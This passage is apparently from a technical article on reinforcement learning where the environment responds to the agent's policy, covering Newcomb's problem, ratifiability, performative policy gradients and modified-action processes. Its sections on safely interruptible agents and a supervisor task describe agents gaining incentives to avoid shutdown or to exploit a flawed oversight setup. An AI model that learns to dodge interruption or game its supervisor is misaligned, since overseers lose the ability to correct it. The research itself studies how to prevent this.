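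Researchers normally judge a reinforcement learning policy by its expected return, and the two-boxing agent's is half of what it could be. A defender of the reward-maximizing view can reply that the contents of the boxes are already fixed when the agent chooses, so in every episode it gets 5 more by taking both boxes than it would by leaving one behind. Philosophers still disagree about whether that makes two-boxing the rational choice.

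### Which policies can a Q-learning agent settle on?

Bell and colleagues use ratifiability, a concept from decision theory, to describe which policies value-based agents can converge to. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected return, given that the agent is following that policy. An agent that always two-boxes gets 5 and would get 0 by one-boxing, so its policy is ratifiable. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because an agent following that policy would get 15 by two-boxing.

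"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a value-based agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that takes only the actions with the highest true Q-values under that same policy. The theorem assumes that the agent becomes greedy in the limit and that, if its policy converges, its Q-values converge to the true values under that policy. If the policy converged to one that sometimes took an inferior action, the learned Q-value of that action would eventually fall below that of a better one. The agent would then stop taking the inferior action, which contradicts the assumption that the policy had converged.

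Q-learning with a table meets the accuracy condition if the agent keeps exploring, the learning rates are suitable, and the environment's response changes continuously with the policy. The theorem also covers a neural network whose Q-values become accurate in the same sense. Without continued exploration, the only guarantee is that all the actions the agent still takes are equally good. An agent that always one-boxed would satisfy this.

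Every task with a continuous response has at least one ratifiable policy, but it may not be a good one. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a is ratifiable, but so is always choosing b, because neither player gains by switching alone. Choosing a with probability 1/3 and b otherwise is also ratifiable, and it averages only 0.67.

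Sometimes the ratifiable policy is the best one. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, the agent should choose each move a third of the time, and some value-based agents learn to do so.

### Agents that never settle

In another puzzle, Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the agent will be. The reward is 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. If the agent stays with probability d, its average reward is 10(1 − d) when it stays and 10d when it flees, so the policy averages 20d(1 − d). The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, for an average of 5.

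An agent that explores like DQN can't follow this policy, because at any moment it takes one action with high probability. With 10% exploration it averages 1.8, and the average falls toward 0 as exploration shrinks. The agent also can't converge, because whichever city it favors becomes the worse choice. Even if it spends half its time in each city over the long run, that doesn't help, because Death responds to its current policy.

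Agents that choose actions with probability proportional to exponentiated Q-values can mix their actions. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0 when Death is there, so the best policy is to flee two thirds of the time. The agents reliably learned this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But in the Repellor Problem, a three-action task that Bell and colleagues designed, an agent close to the only ratifiable policy tends to move away from it. They proved that these agents converge to that policy with probability 0.

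Failing to converge isn't always bad for the agent. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the same action probabilities, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each move a third of the time, which averages −3. Always playing rock would draw every time and average 0. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, mostly greedy agents with 1% exploration kept switching from one favorite move to another, staying with each for longer and longer. At that level of exploration, favoring a single move averages about −0.09, far better than the ratifiable policy.

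Something similar can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent usually one-boxes and rarely explores, with a learning rate of 0.1 and Q-values of 10 for one-boxing and 9.6 for two-boxing. When it two-boxes at random, it gets 15, and the Q-value for two-boxing rises to 10.14. The agent now prefers two-boxing, but the predictor responds to the new policy and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets 5, the Q-value falls to about 9.63, and the agent returns to one-boxing. It averages nearly 10 per episode because its Q-value for two-boxing is inaccurate, mixing payoffs of 15 and 5 from different policies. With the accurate value of 15, the agent would not have returned to one-boxing so soon.

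This is consistent with the theorem because the agent's policy never converges. The good result also depends on the agent's starting behavior. If it usually two-boxes at first, a random one-boxing trial almost always yields a reward of 0, so it doesn't learn to switch.

### What an ordinary policy gradient leaves out

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient algorithms to future work, but the derivative of the average reward in Newcomb's problem shows what these algorithms would do. Write Q₁ for the average payoff from one-boxing and Q₂ for the average payoff from two-boxing. Both depend on p, so

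$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = \underbrace{Q_1 - Q_2}_{-5} \;+\; \underbrace{p\,\frac{dQ_1}{dp} + (1-p)\,\frac{dQ_2}{dp}}_{+10} = 5$$

The −5 is the effect of one-boxing more often while the contents of the boxes stay the same. The +10 is the effect of the predictor filling the opaque box more often. REINFORCE's updates reflect only the −5, because they compare the returns of actions drawn from the current policy and don't account for how those returns would change under a different policy.

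Suppose one adjustable number, h, sets the probability of one-boxing, as in the two-state task, and starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, an average one-boxing episode raises h by 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and an average two-boxing episode lowers it by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. Each happens half the time, so h falls by 0.125 on average. That change lowers the probability of one-boxing to about 47% and the average reward from 7.5 to 7.34. Training continues in this direction until the agent almost always two-boxes, even if a baseline is subtracted from the reward.

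Williams's proof that REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward is correct, but it assumes that the reward for a given action doesn't depend on the policy's weights, and that assumption is false here.

Performative reinforcement learning studies environments that change in response to the policy in use. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes optimal policies from stable ones. A policy is optimal if it earns the highest return when every policy is evaluated in the environment it brings about. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that the stable policy brings about, assuming that environment stays fixed. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is optimal and two-boxing is stable, so stability plays much the same role as ratifiability.

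Ordinary policy gradients tend toward stable policies. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proves that a policy is locally stable exactly when it is a stationary point of the ordinary gradient, which holds the environment fixed. Local stability weights states by how often the current policy visits them, so a locally stable policy can miss better actions in states the agent rarely reaches. When there is only one state, as in Newcomb's problem, local stability is the same as full stability. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) shows that two ordinary policy-gradient methods approach a stable equilibrium when several agents learn together in a class of games. REINFORCE therefore fails in Newcomb's problem for the same reason as Q-learning, even though it doesn't store predictions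 of return.

In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derived the missing part of the gradient for tasks with many states. It has one term for how the policy changes rewards and another for how it changes the transitions between states. In Newcomb's problem, only the reward term applies, and it is the +10. Their algorithm adds estimates of both terms to the ordinary gradient, and in simulations it earned considerably more than methods that look for stable policies. They also proved that, for one class of environments, the algorithm gets within ε + 1/(1 − γ) of the best return, but this guarantee is weak because every policy meets it when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

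### Scoring whole policies

An algorithm can also avoid estimating these terms by trying complete policies and comparing their total rewards. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the gradient by changing the policy slightly in opposite directions and measuring each version's return in the environment it brings about. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing 60% of the time gives an average return of 8, and one-boxing 40% of the time gives 7. Dividing the difference of 1 by the 0.2 difference in probability gives the correct slope of 5.

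Chen and Huang proved that their algorithm approaches a policy that is optimal for reward and an entropy bonus together, if the environment responds smoothly and the bonus is large enough compared with that response. Evolution strategies also score whole policies.

Whole-policy search works only if the environment responds to each version being tested. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box based only on the original policy, which one-boxes half the time. One-boxing then gives a reward of 5 and two-boxing gives 10, whichever version the agent runs. The version that one-boxes 60% of the time averages 7, and the version that does so 40% of the time averages 8. The estimated slope is therefore −5, and whole-policy search would also lead the agent to two-box. The self-driving car's daily experiment has this flaw because other drivers don't know that the car has changed its style.

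Scoring whole policies also takes many runs, because each run gives the algorithm only a total, without identifying which actions produced it. In Chen and Huang's analysis, halving the allowed error requires roughly 16 times as many policy evaluations.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

A policy can also affect the outcome when something changes the agent's actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions as part of its task, it has a reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn the original task as if nobody would interrupt it again.

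Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy rather than as part of its environment. They proved that Q-learning still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided the interruptions let the agent try every action in every state infinitely often. Sarsa doesn't learn that policy, but a small change to its update fixes this. They left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could also ignore interruptions.

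In the two-state task, suppose a supervisor replaces the agent's choice of "take" in B with "back" 90% of the time. Q-learning's target for "go" in A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 with or without the supervisor, because it uses the highest value in B. Sarsa's target uses the value of "back" when the supervisor steps in, so it drops to 0.9 × 1.62 = 1.458. In an appendix to *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) give a correction that adds back the difference, which is 0.342 here for Sarsa and always zero for Q-learning.

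Q-learning updates the entry for the action that was executed, so its table still settles at the usual values. These are accurate predictions of what would follow if the supervisor stopped interfering. The agent therefore goes to B, where it usually has to turn back, and averages a return of about 0.66, even though it could have taken the reward of 1 in A.

Langlois and Everitt generalized this as a modified-action Markov decision process. This is a standard Markov decision process plus a rule that gives the probability of each executed action based on the state and the agent's whole policy. The rule can represent a supervisor, a damaged motor, or errors from compressing a network to fit on a small chip.

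Langlois and Everitt proved what each type of algorithm optimizes in this setting. The last column below shows the average reward in their task with a simulation and a supervisor, calculated from the agents' learned policies.

| What the algorithm looks for | Example | What it finds | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy with the highest total reward | Evolution strategy | The best policy, given the modifications | 2.7 |
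| Q-values that solve the Bellman optimality equation | Q-learning | The policy that would be best without modifications | −2.6 |
| Values based on the next action the policy chooses | Virtual Sarsa | The same policy as Q-learning | −2.6 |
| Values based on the next action executed | Empirical Sarsa | A policy that allows for modifications to later actions but not the current one | 0.6 |

Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. In one example, an action has the highest value unless the policy always chooses it, in which case the environment replaces it with a bad action. So no policy is greedy with respect to its own Q-values, much as no fixed choice of city works in the Death in Damascus problem.

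The proof for whole-policy search covers the objective, but an actual search can still get stuck at a local optimum. In the supervisor task, the evolution strategy found the best policy in all 100 training runs, though it needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms.

Training lowered the Q-learning agents' average reward in that task from 1.8 to −2.6. They started with the policy of choosing reality and completing the task honestly, because all their Q-values were equal and the code happened to break ties in favor of that policy. Their reward fell because they then learned Q-values that were correct for executed actions and favored exploiting the flaw.

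### Q-learning, REINFORCE and an evolution strategy on one task

An appendix to Langlois and Everitt's study adds REINFORCE to the comparison. The task has three levers that pay 1, 0 and −1, and the modification reverses the agent's preferences. If π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to lever a, the probability that the agent pulls it is

$$\frac{e^{-3\pi(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-3\pi(b)}}$$

The agent is therefore least likely to pull the lever its policy favors most. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and the table gives the average results.

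| Algorithm | Policy's probability for the lever paying 1 | For the lever paying 0 | For the lever paying −1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| Evolution strategy | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Q-learning correctly values the levers at 1, 0 and −1. Because its policy always chooses the lever with a reward of 1, the agent actually pulls that lever only 2.4% of the time and each of the others about 49% of the time. Its average reward is therefore about −0.46, compared with 0 for choosing among the levers evenly and about 0.58 for the best possible policy.

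REINFORCE also does worse than choosing evenly. Each time the agent pulls the lever with a reward of −1, the update lowers the policy's probability of choosing that lever, which makes the agent more likely to pull it. Langlois and Everitt left a full account of REINFORCE's behavior to future work.

The Q-learning agent chooses by comparing predictions of return that are correct, at least as predictions about executed actions. The evolution strategy's policy scores actions without predicting anything, yet it gets nearly the maximum reward. Explicitly comparing predicted returns is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the most reward. REINFORCE's low score shows that leaving out the predictions isn't enough either. The evolution strategy did well because its training compared the total rewards of whole policies, modifications included.

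### How unusual is this setting?

This is consistent with the convergence theorem for ordinary environments, and a small change can make the problem ordinary again. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize in a way the predictor doesn't foresee. Bell and colleagues point out that this is a standard Markov decision process. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected reward is 9 for one-boxing and 5 + 1 = 6 for two-boxing, so Q-learning would learn to one-box.

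The supervisor in the two-state task stops being a problem if the code records the action the agent chose instead of the one it executed. The learned Q-values would then reflect that choosing "take" in B usually leads back to A. The value of "go" in A would fall to about 0.91, so the agent would choose the reward of 1 instead. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state. It wouldn't work for their supervisor, whose decision in reality depends on what the agent would do in the simulation.

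In an Atari game, the agent's policy affects the reward only through its actions, so these results don't explain DQN's scores there. Bell and colleagues expect Newcomblike effects to be common when AI systems deal with people or with each other. For example, some people avoid watching a cat video because they know they will then be recommended many more. But Bell and colleagues also think that most real tasks are only partly Newcomblike, which limits how much reward is lost. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem contains k instead of 10 when it is full. The policy's average reward is then 5 + (k − 5)p. If k is below 5, two-boxing is the best policy, and Q-learning loses nothing by ignoring the predictor.

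Some apparent responses to a policy are responses to past actions. If other drivers judge a self-driving car only by how they have seen it drive, their opinion of it could be part of the state. Driving carefully would then affect both the current trip and the drivers' opinion, and a Q-learning agent that could observe the opinion could learn to take both into account. This wouldn't work with someone who had read the car's source code, because they would be responding to what the car would do in situations that had never come up.
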